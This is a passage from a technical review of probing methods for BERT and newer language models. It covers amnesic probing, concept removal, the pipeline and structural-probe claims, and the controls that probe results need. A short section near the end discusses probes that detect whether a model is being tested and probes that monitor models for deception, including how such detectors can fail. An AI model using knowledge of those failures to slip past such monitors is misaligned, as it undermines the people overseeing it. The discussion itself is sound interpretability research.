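That figure isn't reliable either, because the drops follow exactly the order of the number of directions removed, from dependency labels down to phrase ends, so they partly reflect how much of each vector was left. Elazar and colleagues decline to rank the properties by importance because the removals differ in size. The result for phrase boundaries doesn't depend on such a ranking, and it refutes the general claim that a network's next step uses whatever a probe can decode.

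Giulianelli and colleagues found a decodable feature that a network used, while another study found decodable features that did not affect the step it tested. These findings are compatible, although Belinkov presents the two studies' conclusions as contrary.

### Damage to correlated features

INLP removes whatever its probes rely on, which may include more than the property they are trained to predict. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can happen even under ideal conditions. For example, if a vector's first number alone determines the label and its second belongs to another feature, a probe may still use both numbers, and INLP then removes part of the other feature too.

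| Vector | Label | After removing direction (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (3, −1) | + | (2, −2) |
| (1, 1) | + | (0, 0) |
| (−1, −1) | − | (0, 0) |
| (−3, 1) | − | (−2, 2) |

A probe that used only the first number would be 100% accurate. But training a linear classifier such as the ones in INLP places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. Those examples are 1 unit from the boundary if the probe uses only the first number and 1.41 units away if it weights both numbers equally, so training produces a probe with direction (1, 1).

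Removing it damages the second number. A later layer that reads only that number could distinguish (1, 1) from (−1, −1) before the removal but not after. The layer's performance would drop even though it never used the property, and a researcher using amnesic probing could mistake the drop for evidence that it did. The removal is also incomplete, because the first number still separates the other two vectors.

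Kumar and colleagues tested for this error with classifiers that could not have used the property being removed. One classifier detected contradictions between sentences, and the property was the presence of negation words such as "never". All its training examples had the same value for that property, so removing negation should not have lowered its accuracy. But whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data given to INLP, repeated removal eventually reduced the classifier to guessing. In two similar experiments on tweets, accuracy ended below 60%, where guessing gives 50%.

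Comparing the damage with that from removing random directions would not reveal this error, because a correlated feature usually matters more to the task than a random direction does. Restoring the labels might reveal it, but only if the labels can't replace the lost feature. Such correlations are common among linguistic properties. Part of speech, for example, is closely tied to word identity, which BERT needs to predict words.

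### A repeat with fewer directions

Removing hundreds of directions also leaves vectors unlike any that the network received in training. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) measured the change with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. After INLP removed detailed parts of speech, the average similarity between BERT's vectors and the originals was 0.37. The network may make wrong predictions from such vectors more because the input is unfamiliar than because grammatical information is missing.

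They therefore repeated three of the amnesic experiments with two gentler methods. Mean projection removes one direction per label, the one running from the average of the vectors with that label to the average of the rest. LEACE also needed only one direction per label here, and its inventors proved that it removes everything a linear probe could use. For detailed part-of-speech labels, each method removed 45 directions, while INLP removed 765. The table shows BERT's accuracy at predicting visible words, which was 94.1% before removal.

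| Method | Dependency labels removed | Random | Detailed parts of speech removed | Random | Broad parts of speech removed | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 | 4.7 | 14.6 | 4.9 | 73.0 | 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 | 94.0 | 65.4 | 93.9 | 86.9 | 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 | 93.7 | 71.0 | 94.0 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

With INLP, removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones for two of the three properties, so the original result for detailed parts of speech did not replicate. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute this to random factors in INLP, which needed more rounds in their experiment than in the original.

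Gentler removal methods also suggest that BERT's word prediction depends on detailed parts of speech and dependency labels, but the effect is much smaller than in the original experiment. Removing detailed parts of speech lowered accuracy by 23 to 29 points, compared with 82 originally, while random removal had almost no effect. Removing dependency labels lowered it by 7 to 15 points, compared with 87. Most of the damage in the original experiment therefore came from the method of removal. These figures are from single runs, although the researchers say that their repeated runs gave similar results.

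The smaller figures could also be too low, because all three methods remove only information that a linear probe can find. The risk is small at the end of the network, where BERT only multiplies each vector by its matrix of word embeddings to score the possible words. The risk is greater in earlier layers, because non-linear steps follow them. When Elazar and colleagues removed broad parts of speech from any one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points. The later layers may have recovered the property from non-linear traces, or recomputed it from the neighbouring words.

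### Switching a property

Removing a property leaves the network with something that real text almost never contains, such as a word with no part of speech. The alternative is to change the property's value, for example from singular to plural, as Giulianelli and colleagues did for subjects whose number the network had stored wrongly.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared the two approaches on BERT. They used sentences like "the boy with the keys [hidden verb] the door", where the verb must agree with "boy", not "keys". A good intervention on the subject's number should fully change that number (completeness) and leave the other noun's number alone (selectivity, though not in Hewitt and Liang's sense). They measured both with separate probes, trained on sentences in which the two numbers were statistically independent, so that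 the probes would not rely on the wrong noun.

They scored each method by the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, which is low if either is low. An intervention that does nothing, for example, is perfectly selective but scores low because it leaves the property unchanged. They found a trade-off between completeness and selectivity, and no method was reliable at every layer. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes the same trade-off, noting that a more powerful intervention may change the property more thoroughly but cause more unintended damage.

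Switching was more complete and more reliable than removal at every layer, and the more reliable methods had larger effects on BERT's choice of verb. Canby and colleagues therefore argue that Kumar and colleagues' criticism applies mainly to removal and is not a reason to stop intervening on representations. Their comparison supports this for subject number in one network. But it relies on probes to judge whether an intervention worked, and a probe can respond to a change that would not affect what the network does.

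### Do causal tests agree with probes?

Probes and causal tests agree in some experiments and not in others. Belinkov's survey cites a 2021 study by Lovering and colleagues in which networks tended to use a feature in their predictions when it was easy to extract, as measured by description length. It also cites Tamkin and colleagues, who found that features with high probe scores did not always matter when they fine-tuned a network on the same task.

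Recent studies have found similarly mixed results outside grammar. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares two models that process both images and text. Probes were at least 99.9% accurate at every layer of both. Changing the vectors along a single direction had the intended effect on spatial information in one model, but changing them along one or several directions had no selective effect in the other. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examines a probe that detects truthfulness in a language model. The features closest to the probe's direction were not necessarily the ones that affected the model's behaviour. Statistics on how strongly each feature was active helped to find the influential ones, but confirming them still required interventions.

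A network's answer can also depend on vectors from which probes decode little about that answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision networks that count objects, using patching, which replaces some of a network's vectors with those from another input. In the middle layers, patching the vectors for the objects changed the answer, although probes found little information about the count there. In the final layer, probes decoded the count accurately from the object vectors, but patching them no longer affected the answer. Patching can identify which vectors matter, but not whether they carry the count itself or an intermediate signal from which later layers compute it. Distinguishing between these requires a way to decode the vectors, such as a probe.

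## Which early findings about where and how networks encode syntax held up?

Two probing papers made the best-known claims about how BERT arranges syntax. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) reported that BERT's layers handle linguistic tasks in the same order as older language software. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) reported that distances between BERT's word vectors reproduce whole syntax trees. Both papers came out a few months before control tasks. The most informative later tests of the two claims kept the same labels and network but changed the sentences used to score the probes.

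### Finding a task's place in the layers

Older programs for analysing text usually tagged parts of speech, then parsed the sentence, found names, assigned semantic roles, and finally worked out which phrases referred to the same thing. Each stage could use the results of earlier stages. Tenney, Das and Pavlick measured in two ways which of BERT's layers helped with each task, using edge probing, in which a probe labels one or two given spans of words.

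The first uses mixing weights. The probe receives a weighted average of all the layers:

$$h_i = \gamma \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\ell\, h_i^{(\ell)}$$

Here $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the vector for word $i$ at layer $\ell$, the weights $s_\ell$ are positive and add up to 1, and $\gamma$ rescales the result. The probe learns these weights along with its other parameters. Their centre of gravity, $\sum_\ell \ell\, s_\ell$, gives an average depth for the task. If a probe puts weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 on layers 1, 2 and 3, the centre of gravity is 2.1.

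A layer can get a large weight without adding anything new, because neighbouring layers contain much of the same information and the probe can divide its weight between them in many ways. The second measure, cumulative scoring, therefore looks at what each layer adds. The researchers train one probe on layer 0 alone, which has no sentence context, another on layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the top. The gain from layer $\ell$ is the difference between two successive scores, and the expected layer is the average depth of these gains:

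$$\Delta^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{Score}(P^{(\ell)}) - \mathrm{Score}(P^{(\ell-1)}) \qquad \mathbb{E}[\ell] = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\,\Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta^{(\ell)}}$$

The scores below are invented, for a network with four contextual layers.

| Layers available | Tagging score | Gain | Coreference score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | | 80 | |
| 0–1 | 94 | 4 | 81 | 1 |
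| 0–2 | 96 | 2 | 83 | 2 |
| 0–3 | 96 | 0 | 87 | 4 |
| 0–4 | 96 | 0 | 89 | 2 |

For tagging, the expected layer is (1 × 4 + 2 × 2) / 6, or about 1.3. For coreference, it is 25 / 9, or about 2.8. These figures describe where the scores rise, so a low expected layer for tagging does not show whether parts of speech can still be decoded perfectly from layer 4.

Tenney, Das and Pavlick found that BERT's layers follow the same order as older language-processing software: part-of-speech tagging, parsing, named entities, semantic roles, then coreference. This order holds on average, and single sentences could depart from it. In one example, from baseball writing, a player "smoked toronto". With only the lower layers, the probe labelled "toronto" as a place. With higher layers available, the probes identified it as the thing that was smoked, and the label changed to an organisation, the team. A strict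 pipeline would not correct an earlier stage in this way.

Tenney, Das and Pavlick also warned that observing a pattern "does not tell us how it is used". They gave their paper a bolder title, but an order among probe scores does not show that BERT uses each stage's results to compute the next.

### Short examples and long ones

*Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* (Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend, 2021) repeated the measurement on the smaller BERT with seven of the tasks. It confirmed the results but disputed the interpretation, because the tasks differ in the distance between the words they involve as well as in their place in linguistic theory. A name is usually two or three words long, while coreference may link phrases at opposite ends of a paragraph. If BERT needs more layers to connect distant words, coreference will appear in later layers whether or not it involves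 meaning.

They defined an example's context length as the distance between the first and last words the probe has to label. For coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relation classification, the expected layer rose as they included longer examples. When they compared dependencies and named entities within narrow ranges of context length, dependencies had the lower expected layer in every range. But the order reversed when they compared only long dependency examples (nine words or more) with only short named entity examples (three to five).

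With invented figures, the reversal works like this:

| Task | Expected layer, short examples | Expected layer, long examples | Share of long examples | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 3 | 5 | 90% | 4.8 |
| Named entities | 4 | 6 | 10% | 4.2 |

Dependencies come before named entities at each length but after them overall, because most of the dependency examples are long. Giving both tasks the same mixture of lengths corrects this. With 90% long examples for each, named entities average 5.8 and dependencies 4.8, so dependencies come first again.

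When Slobodkin and colleagues applied this correction to real pairs of tasks, the gap between the tasks' expected layers grew more than fiftyfold in one pair, a change of 1.24 layers, and shrank by 86%, or 0.73 layers, in another. In some pairs, the order of the two tasks reversed. By choosing the lengths for each task separately, an experimenter could produce 196 different rankings of the seven tasks.

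That number has become the paper's best-known result, but it is weaker evidence against the pipeline than it sounds. Seven tasks can be ranked in 5,040 ways, and an experimenter free to pick the lengths could produce only about 4% of those rankings, so the kind of task does constrain the order. For dependencies and names, matching the lengths even restored the textbook order, with parsing before named entity recognition. The seven tasks also did not include part-of-speech tagging, the first stage of the pipeline.

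One could also object that long distances are part of what makes coreference a higher-level task, so controlling for length removes some of the effect being studied. If so, the order is real, but it runs from local to distant relations at least as much as from syntax to meaning. Zhang and Bowman had seen a hint of this in an LSTM with random weights, where distant words tended to be easier to identify from the second layer than from the first. BERT differs because any position can draw on any other within a single layer, and only an untrained BERT could show how much of the order comes from the architecture.

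Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, re-examined the evidence for the pipeline claim and for a similar claim by Jawahar and colleagues that BERT keeps surface features in its lower layers, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. They concluded that the separation into stages lacked conclusive empirical support. Using their own probe, GridLoc, which takes account of token positions, training rounds and random seeds as well as layers, they found stronger regularities than those across layers. They still thought that BERT's structure had a linguistic basis, but that layers alone were a poor way to describe it.

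### Does the order appear in newer models?

Li and Subramani probed 25 models, including Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, across six languages. Their linear probes identified a word's lexeme best in the first few layers and worse with depth. Accuracy fell from about 0.9 to 0.3 in DeBERTa V3 Large, a relative of BERT, and from 0.95 to 0.25 in Turkish. The accuracy of MLP probes fell less, so the later layers still held some of the information in a form that a linear probe could not recover. Accuracy on inflection hardly changed with depth, staying between 0.9 and 1.0 in most models and languages.

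Li and Subramani take this to extend the hierarchical view of BERT to newer models. The lexeme result fits that view, although the probes' near-zero selectivity on lexemes makes it weaker evidence. The inflection result fits less well, because number and tense belong to grammar, yet probes could recover them equally well throughout the network. Neither property comes from the later stages of the pipeline, so these results do not settle whether syntax comes before meaning. An October 2025 version of the paper, *Echoes of BERT*, tested that order with eight tasks on 25 models and reported that the general progression persists. This replication makes it unlikely that the order was specific to BERT, but it addresses the objection about context length only if the examples for the different tasks have matching lengths.

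Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026) tried to settle the matter without probes in *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*. Their results favour early syntax and late semantics, even though Penn had co-written the 2022 critique. For each token in a text, the method compares the angle between its vector and every other token's vector with the length of those other vectors. If tokens pointing in a similar direction tend to be shorter, the token is a "repelling magnet". If they tend to be longer, it is an "attracting magnet". The strength of the magnet is the share of the variation in length that the angle explains.

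Researchers ran 100 paragraphs of about 200 words through BERT, GPT-2 and small versions of Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2. In the early layers, the repelling magnets were mostly function words such as "the" and "was". The correlation between a token's magnet strength and whether it was a content or function word reached 0.8, then declined with depth as many magnets switched polarity. The researchers interpreted the early layers as a syntactic regime and the later ones as a semantic regime.

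The first half of that reading is doubtful. Whether a word is a function word depends almost entirely on which word it is, and the early layers are close to the context-free input. Function words are also by far the most frequent words in English, so a geometry that reflected only frequency could produce the same correlation. Avoiding a probe removes the worry that the probe learned the task, but the result could still reflect word identity.

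In a causal test, they fine-tuned BERT on several tasks and then replaced the vectors of strong magnets with zeros. Deleting repelling magnets in the early layers reduced part-of-speech accuracy from 91% to below 10% but spared the semantic tasks, while deleting attracting magnets in the late layers hurt the semantic tasks but spared part-of-speech tagging. As a control, they deleted equal numbers of random tokens. But the two interventions deleted different kinds of token as well as acting at different depths. A tagger has to label "the" and "was", whereas a classifier can judge a film review without them. To attribute the contrast to depth, the test would have to delete the same words in the early and late layers.

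These studies also measure "early" differently. Hewitt and Manning's probe recovered syntax trees best from layer 15 or 16 of BERT-large's 24 layers, and from layer 7 of BERT-base's 12. Cumulative scoring puts parsing near the start of the sequence because it records where scores begin to rise, whereas a single-layer probe puts it in the middle because it records where they peak. Both results can be true of the same network, so whether BERT handles syntax early depends on the measure.

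### Turning a tree into distances

Hewitt and Manning asked about the shape of the vectors at a given layer. In *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post about the work, Hewitt uses the sentence "The chef who went to the store was out of food". It contains the string "the store was out of food", but the chef is the one who has run out. In the syntax tree, "chef" is one edge away from "was", while "store" is four edges away. Every pair of words has such a distance. Pairs at distance 1 are linked directly in the tree, so the distances determine the tree, apart from the direction of its edges.

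Vectors have distances as well. The ordinary squared distance between two word vectors is

$$(h_i-h_j)^\top(h_i-h_j)$$

which adds up the squared differences in all of their numbers. A network has to store much more than syntax in those numbers, so there is no reason for this sum to match the tree. The structural probe therefore multiplies each vector by a matrix $B$ first, which can drop some directions and stretch or combine others. Putting $Bh$ in place of $h$ gives

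$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2=\big(B(h_i-h_j)\big)^\top\big(B(h_i-h_j)\big)=(h_i-h_j)^\top B^\top B\,(h_i-h_j)$$

The probe learns only $B$, which is the same for every word in every sentence. Training adjusts $B$ to make the squared distances as close as possible to the tree distances in the Penn Treebank.

In "Dogs chase cats", both nouns depend on the verb. A layer might represent "dogs" as (1, 0, 4), "chase" as (0, 0, 1) and "cats" as (0, 1, 4), where the third number separates nouns from verbs. If $B$ drops the third number, the words move to (1, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 1).

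| Pair | Edges in the tree | Squared distance before $B$ | Squared distance after $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs, chase | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| chase, cats | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| dogs, cats | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Before the transformation, the two nouns are the closest pair because they belong to the same word class. Afterwards, the distances match the tree exactly.

The example also shows why the probe uses squared distances. With ordinary distances, two nouns that are each 1 unit from the verb and 2 units from each other must lie on opposite sides of it, so a third dependent of the verb could not be 2 units from both. With squared distances, each dependent can lie at right angles to the others as seen from the verb, and by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance between any two is 1 + 1 = 2. Hewitt and Manning also found that squared distances worked considerably better in practice.

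A second probe recovers the direction of the edges by learning a matrix that maps each word's vector to one whose squared length equals the word's depth in the tree. In the example, the matrix that works for distance also works for depth, because it gives "chase", the root, a length of 0 and the nouns a length of 1.

### How much of the tree the probe recovered

To score the distance probe, Hewitt and Manning joined the words of each test sentence into the tree with the smallest total predicted distance. They then calculated the percentage of the treebank's edges that this tree contained, ignoring direction. The table also gives the percentage of sentences in which the depth probe identified the correct root.

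| Vectors | Edges recovered | Root identified |
|---|---|---|
| None: each word linked to the next | 48.9 | 2.9 |
| ELMo, context-free layer | 26.8 | 54.3 |
| Averages of those vectors, weighted towards nearby words | 51.7 | 54.3 |
| Untrained LSTM on the context-free layer | 59.8 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, first contextual layer | 77.0 | 86.5 |
| Smaller BERT, layer 7 | 79.8 | 88.0 |
| Larger BERT, layer 15 | 82.5 | 89.4 |

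Nearly half of all edges in English parse trees link adjacent words, so linking each word to the next is a demanding baseline. The larger BERT beat this baseline by 33.6 points and beat the untrained network by 22.7. The untrained network was an LSTM that used ELMo's trained word vectors, so comparing it with BERT mixes the effect of training with a change of architecture. ELMo is a cleaner comparison because it had the same word vectors and a similar design, and it beat the untrained network by 17.2 points.

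These gaps are much larger than those in part-of-speech tagging, where an MLP probe did almost as well on an untrained LSTM as on ELMo. The difference is probably due to the form of the probe. At full size, $B$ has over a million weights for the larger BERT, as many as the MLPs that memorised Hewitt and Liang's arbitrary tags, but it can only measure distances, so it cannot use the rest of the sentence or combine cues non-linearly. Restricting $B$ to 64 or 128 output dimensions did not reduce accuracy, so the tree is encoded in a small part of the vector.

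The restriction also means that the probe is not a very good parser. In a later comparison, a conventional parser with equally few weights recovered more edges in seven of nine languages. Hewitt and Manning had expected a deep network to parse more accurately from the same vectors, but they were testing a narrower hypothesis, that every pair of words has the right distance in one fixed geometry. Unlike tagging accuracy, success in this test is evidence about how the network organises its vectors.

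The trees were still imperfect. Hewitt's blog post shows some in which "the" attaches to a verb, which no parser would do. But in the same examples, the subject stays close to its verb even with several plural nouns between them.

### Syntax with invented words

The structural probe could take an obvious shortcut by relying on word meaning. Dogs typically chase cats, for example, so a matrix trained on thousands of parsed sentences could learn to place "dog", "chase" and "cat" close together, and the result would often match the correct syntax.

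Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, removed the cues from word meaning that a probe could use in place of syntax. They trained two syntactic probes, including the structural probe, on ordinary text and tested them on sentences like those in Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky", which kept the function words and grammatical endings but replaced the content words with invented ones. For example, "The dogs chased the cats" might become "The florps granked the bivels", in which English speakers can still easily find the subject.

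The probes did worse with every network, including BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, on the invented sentences, whose content words have lost nearly all their meaning. For one of the two probes, the share of edges recovered fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points. The networks still beat the baselines in most cases, but by much less. With one probe, BERT's lead shrank by 53%.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell concluded that syntactic probes do not properly isolate syntax, because the text they are trained on is full of semantic cues. The fall in score supports this, but part of it may come from the network rather than the probe. BERT was not trained on "florps" and has to split it into fragments, so it may analyze the sentence less accurately. Training a new probe on invented sentences would help to separate the two causes. If the score recovered, the vectors had encoded the trees all along and the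 original probe had relied on the wrong directions to find them.

The probe performance that survived can also be interpreted in more than one way. Endings such as "-ed", function words and word order were still available, and a probe might use them without any representation of a whole tree. But these same cues define a sentence's syntax for a human reader of "Jabberwocky", so it is hard to say what purer evidence would be. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell end by asking what score would amount to knowing syntax, and nobody has a principled answer.

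### Failed inferences and false conclusions

Critics showed that the evidence for each finding would have turned up even if the finding were false. This undermines the inference from that evidence, but showing that a finding is false takes evidence against it. Later accounts have sometimes treated the criticism as if it refuted the findings themselves.

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Across the original examples, BERT's expected layers run from simpler tasks to coreference | Confirmed |
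| The order reflects a progression from syntax to meaning | Weakened |
| BERT uses the results of one stage to compute the next | Untested by these experiments |
| A fixed linear map recovers far more of the tree from trained vectors than from untrained ones | Confirmed for ordinary text |
| The distances represent syntax independently of word meaning | Weakened |
| BERT uses the distances to predict words | Untested by these experiments |

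None of these claims has been overturned. The progression from syntax to meaning would be overturned if semantic tasks came first once the tasks were matched for length, or if an untrained BERT showed the same order. There is already some evidence against the claim that BERT works in stages. Elazar and colleagues removed information about broad parts of speech from early layers, and probes could still largely recover it from later ones. This could not have happened if BERT tagged each word once and passed the result along.

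The structural probe has held up better than the pipeline because it was put through a test it could have failed outright. If BERT's entire lead had disappeared when invented words replaced familiar ones, the probe would have been measuring which words tend to occur together. About half of the lead disappeared, and how much of that half reflected syntax depends on whether invented words cause errors in the probe or in the network.

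## What do probe results on current language models need to show?

Researchers now train probes on language models to detect whether a user sounds angry, whether a document answers a question, or whether the model is being tested. Some offer a probe's accuracy as evidence that the model represents the property it detects. Others want to use the probe to monitor the model's vectors while the model runs and flag problems, such as possible deception of the user.

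These two uses need different tests. Suppose a probe separates test questions from ordinary conversation by responding to numbers, because many of the test questions are arithmetic problems. Its accuracy would not be evidence that the model represents being tested, but the probe would still work as a detector as long as tests contained numbers and conversations did not. A probe may also find a representation in short prompts and then fail as a detector on long ones. A probe offered as evidence therefore needs controls for what the probe and the input text contribute to its accuracy, while a detector needs to work on kinds of data it was not trained on.

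### Why shuffled labels always give chance

Huq, Child and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Before Answering*, probed 16 language models for a property that matters in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A RAG system searches a collection of documents and gives the model what it finds, along with the user's question. The documents may contain the answer, lack it, or contradict each other. Huq and colleagues made three versions of each of 2,391 questions, one for each case, and gave each version five documents. They replaced names and other entities in the documents so that the models could not answer from memory.

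The probe was a linear classifier trained on a vector for the last token of the prompt. It chose the correct label out of three for 69% to 91% of test examples, depending on the model. As a control, Huq and colleagues shuffled the labels across examples and retrained the probe, and its average accuracy fell to 33.2%. They took this as a sign that the probe depends on meaningful labels and is not "simply separating arbitrary classes".

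But this control would have given about 33% for any probe. Shuffling breaks every connection between an example and its label, so nothing that the probe memorises in training applies to a new example. If $p_k$ is the share of test examples to which the probe gives label $k$, and each label is correct for a third of them, the expected accuracy is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{3} p_k \times \frac{1}{3} = \frac{1}{3}$$

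because the shares $p_k$ add up to 1. This is equally true of a linear probe, a huge MLP and a lookup table that has stored every training label. In Hewitt and Liang's control task, by contrast, memorised tags still applied to new text.

The difference matters in the RAG study because a more powerful probe was sometimes more accurate. On the one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, replacing the linear probe with an MLP raised validation accuracy from 73% to 83%. As with Hewitt and Liang's probes on ELMo, the gain could come from the model's vectors or from the stronger probe. Shuffling the labels wouldn't show which, because both probes would score about 33%.

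Shuffling the labels is still useful for finding mistakes in an experiment. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, requires a random-label check because if a probe seems to beat chance on random labels, the experiment has a leak, usually in how the researcher standardised or split the data. Repeated shuffling also shows how much scores vary by luck. In the RAG study, the standard deviation was about 1.3 points, so even the lowest score on the real labels, 69%, is far outside the range of chance. Something in the vectors predicts the label, but a much simpler program might be able to find the same thing in the text.

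### Fifty-three points or nine

Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, ran both kinds of control. They probed Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for ten emotions, using 400 short descriptions of situations that crowd workers had written for each emotion. They averaged the model's vectors over each description's tokens and trained a linear probe at every layer. They used cross-validation to select layer 11, where the probe identified the emotion in 63.6% of held-out descriptions.

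| Classifier | Accuracy (%) | Lead of the layer-11 probe |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-11 probe, trained on shuffled labels | 10.6 | 53.0 |
| Nearest average vector, layer 11 | 52.1 | 11.5 |
| Linear probe on context-free token vectors | 54.5 | 9.1 |
| TF-IDF, text only | 54.6 | 9.0 |
| Linear probe, layer 11 | 63.6 | |

TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) represents a text by the words in it, giving more weight to words that are rare in the collection. A linear classifier on these weights doesn't use the language model, but it can still do well here because many descriptions name the emotion. One of the "afraid" texts begins "I was scared when I saw a mountain lion", and a "grateful" one contains the word "thankful". Other texts don't name the emotion, such as "Someone broke my window with a soccer ball", which is labeled "angry".

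The probe beats a classifier with nothing to learn from by 53 points and a text-only classifier by 9. Only the 9-point margin supports a claim that the model does more with emotion than pass on emotion words. With 800 test descriptions, the standard error of each score is under 2 points, so this margin is probably not due to chance. Bollepally and colleagues report the text-only score in their abstract, next to the headline result.

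Llama's context-free token vectors already place similar words close together, while TF-IDF cannot use a word that never occurred in its training texts. If this grouping alone explained the probe's 9-point lead over TF-IDF, a probe on the context-free vectors should also have beaten TF-IDF, but it scored no higher. The lead therefore arises in the layers that combine words. The study does not show whether those layers had to be trained, because none of its baselines is an untrained network.

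The gain also varied between pairs of emotions. Bollepally and colleagues trained classifiers to tell two emotions apart, where guessing would give 50%.

| Pair | Model's vectors (%) | TF-IDF (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Afraid, terrified | 60.3 | 61.4 |
| Angry, furious | 60.9 | 57.2 |
| Devastated, sad | 75.5 | 66.7 |
| Sad, hopeful | 97.5 | 88.1 |
| Furious, grateful | 98.0 | 87.5 |

They take the higher scores on dissimilar emotions to indicate that the model's internal structure reflects the relationships among emotions. But TF-IDF produces much the same pattern without a language model. People describe fear and terror in similar words, and one person's "afraid" may be another's "terrified", so the pattern could come from the texts and their labels.

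### Which text-only classifier?

In the RAG study, TF-IDF scored 35.6%, barely above chance, so the probe passed the text-only control as well as the shuffled one. But the text-only control was easy to pass. Every question appears in all three versions, so the three classes have nearly the same vocabulary, and a classifier that weighs words one at a time can hardly tell them apart. Passing this control may therefore not make the evidence stronger than the emotion study's.

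The classes do differ in how the documents relate to one another. To create a contradiction, Huq and colleagues included the document with the answer and a copy with only the answer changed. The other two versions contain no such pair by design. A program could probably find most of the contradictions by looking for two nearly identical documents, without understanding any of them. It might also separate many of the answerable questions from the unanswerable ones by counting how many of the question's words occur together in one document. A linear classifier on TF-IDF features can't make either comparison.

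The study's other checks don't settle this. A second text-only baseline, a model that judges whether one text follows from another, scored 36.9%, but it wasn't trained on the three labels. Huq and colleagues also translated the documents of 60 examples into another language and back, and the probe still scored 83% and 80% on two models. Translation changes the wording, but two nearly identical documents would probably stay nearly identical. A better control would add examples in which one document copies another except for an irrelevant detail. If the probe labelled these as contradictions, it would be detecting repetition.

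Braun argues for building the strongest possible classifier from the surface differences between the classes. He studied benchmark contamination, in which a model sees test questions during training. A contamination probe is trained to separate items the model may have seen from items it can't have seen, and it will use any difference between the two sets.

Braun reports that another team's probe for distinguishing texts a model had seen from texts it had not reached an AUROC of 0.698 when the seen texts were older and might therefore differ in topic. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen seen text above a randomly chosen unseen one, so guessing would score 0.5. When both sets came from the same dataset and did not differ in date, the probe reached 0.540 and 0.519. This second test used different models, which had seen the texts only once or twice, so the dates may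 not explain the whole drop.

Braun's own surface classifier combines averaged context-free token vectors, TF-IDF on short character sequences, simple measures such as length, and statistics on how predictable the text is to an independent language model. Braun found that subtracting this classifier's accuracy from the probe's can give badly misleading results. He simulated data with no contamination, on which a test at the usual 5% level should give a false alarm about one time in twenty. The false alarm rate was 3% with 96 features in the surface classifier and 99% with 1,200.

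With the larger feature set, the control classifier had more weights to estimate from the same number of examples, and it estimated them less well. Its accuracy fell from 65.2% to 57.0%, which increased the probe's lead. The same could happen with TF-IDF, which gives every word its own feature. In the emotion study, TF-IDF and the probe on context-free vectors agreed closely, which is some reassurance that the text-only score isn't much too low.

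Braun's solution is to test how accuracy changes across layers instead of how high it is. Let $a_\ell$ be the probe's accuracy at layer $\ell$ and $c$ the surface classifier's accuracy. If the weights $w_\ell$ add up to zero, $c$ drops out:

$$\sum_\ell w_\ell\,(a_\ell - c) = \sum_\ell w_\ell\, a_\ell$$

For example, if accuracy is 60% at the first layer and 66% at the last, weights of −1 and 1 give 6 points, regardless of the surface classifier's accuracy. But surface features can also become easier or harder to decode with depth. Braun therefore runs a placebo comparison between two groups of texts that differ on the surface, none of which the model is thought to have seen, and subtracts the result.

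The method worked in simulation but was less reliable on real models from the Pythia family. When Braun repeated the placebo comparison with different random splits, the correction varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the scores did under shuffled labels. His one significant result had a p-value of 0.0075, which rose to 0.0745 once he allowed for this variation, and he reports no contamination in any of the comparisons. A probe's control score is also an estimate, so the probe's lead over it is subject to uncertainty in both scores.

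### Random vectors and random networks

Researchers sometimes randomise the vectors instead of the labels. Bei, Chun and colleagues (2026), in *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?*, sorted 5,088 tokens from the first five chapters of *Pride and Prejudice* into character, time, space, causality and "others". A linear probe on BERT's last layer labelled 94% of test tokens correctly. As a control, they used random vectors with the same number of dimensions and the same variance as BERT's, and the probe scored 47%. They concluded that the gap confirms BERT encodes meaningful narrative information.

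These random vectors have no connection to the text. "Elizabeth" gets one vector in the training data and an unrelated one in the test data, so the probe can't recognise the name. The inputs and labels are again independent, so the result is the same as with shuffled labels. A probe with no information could score about 70% by always answering "others", because about 70% of the tokens have that label. The control probe scored only 47% because Bei and colleagues had weighted the rare categories heavily in training, which led it to guess them too often.

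An untrained network is a harder baseline to beat because its vectors still identify the word and contain some information about neighbouring words. In this dataset, the word alone reveals a lot about its label. Pronouns make up 59.9% of the character tokens and proper nouns another 18.9%. The 25 causality tokens are occurrences of seven words, including "because" and "therefore". The researchers also split the tokens at random, so the probe's training data contains many of the same words from the same chapters as its test data. A lookup table might achieve much of the improvement from 70% to 94%.

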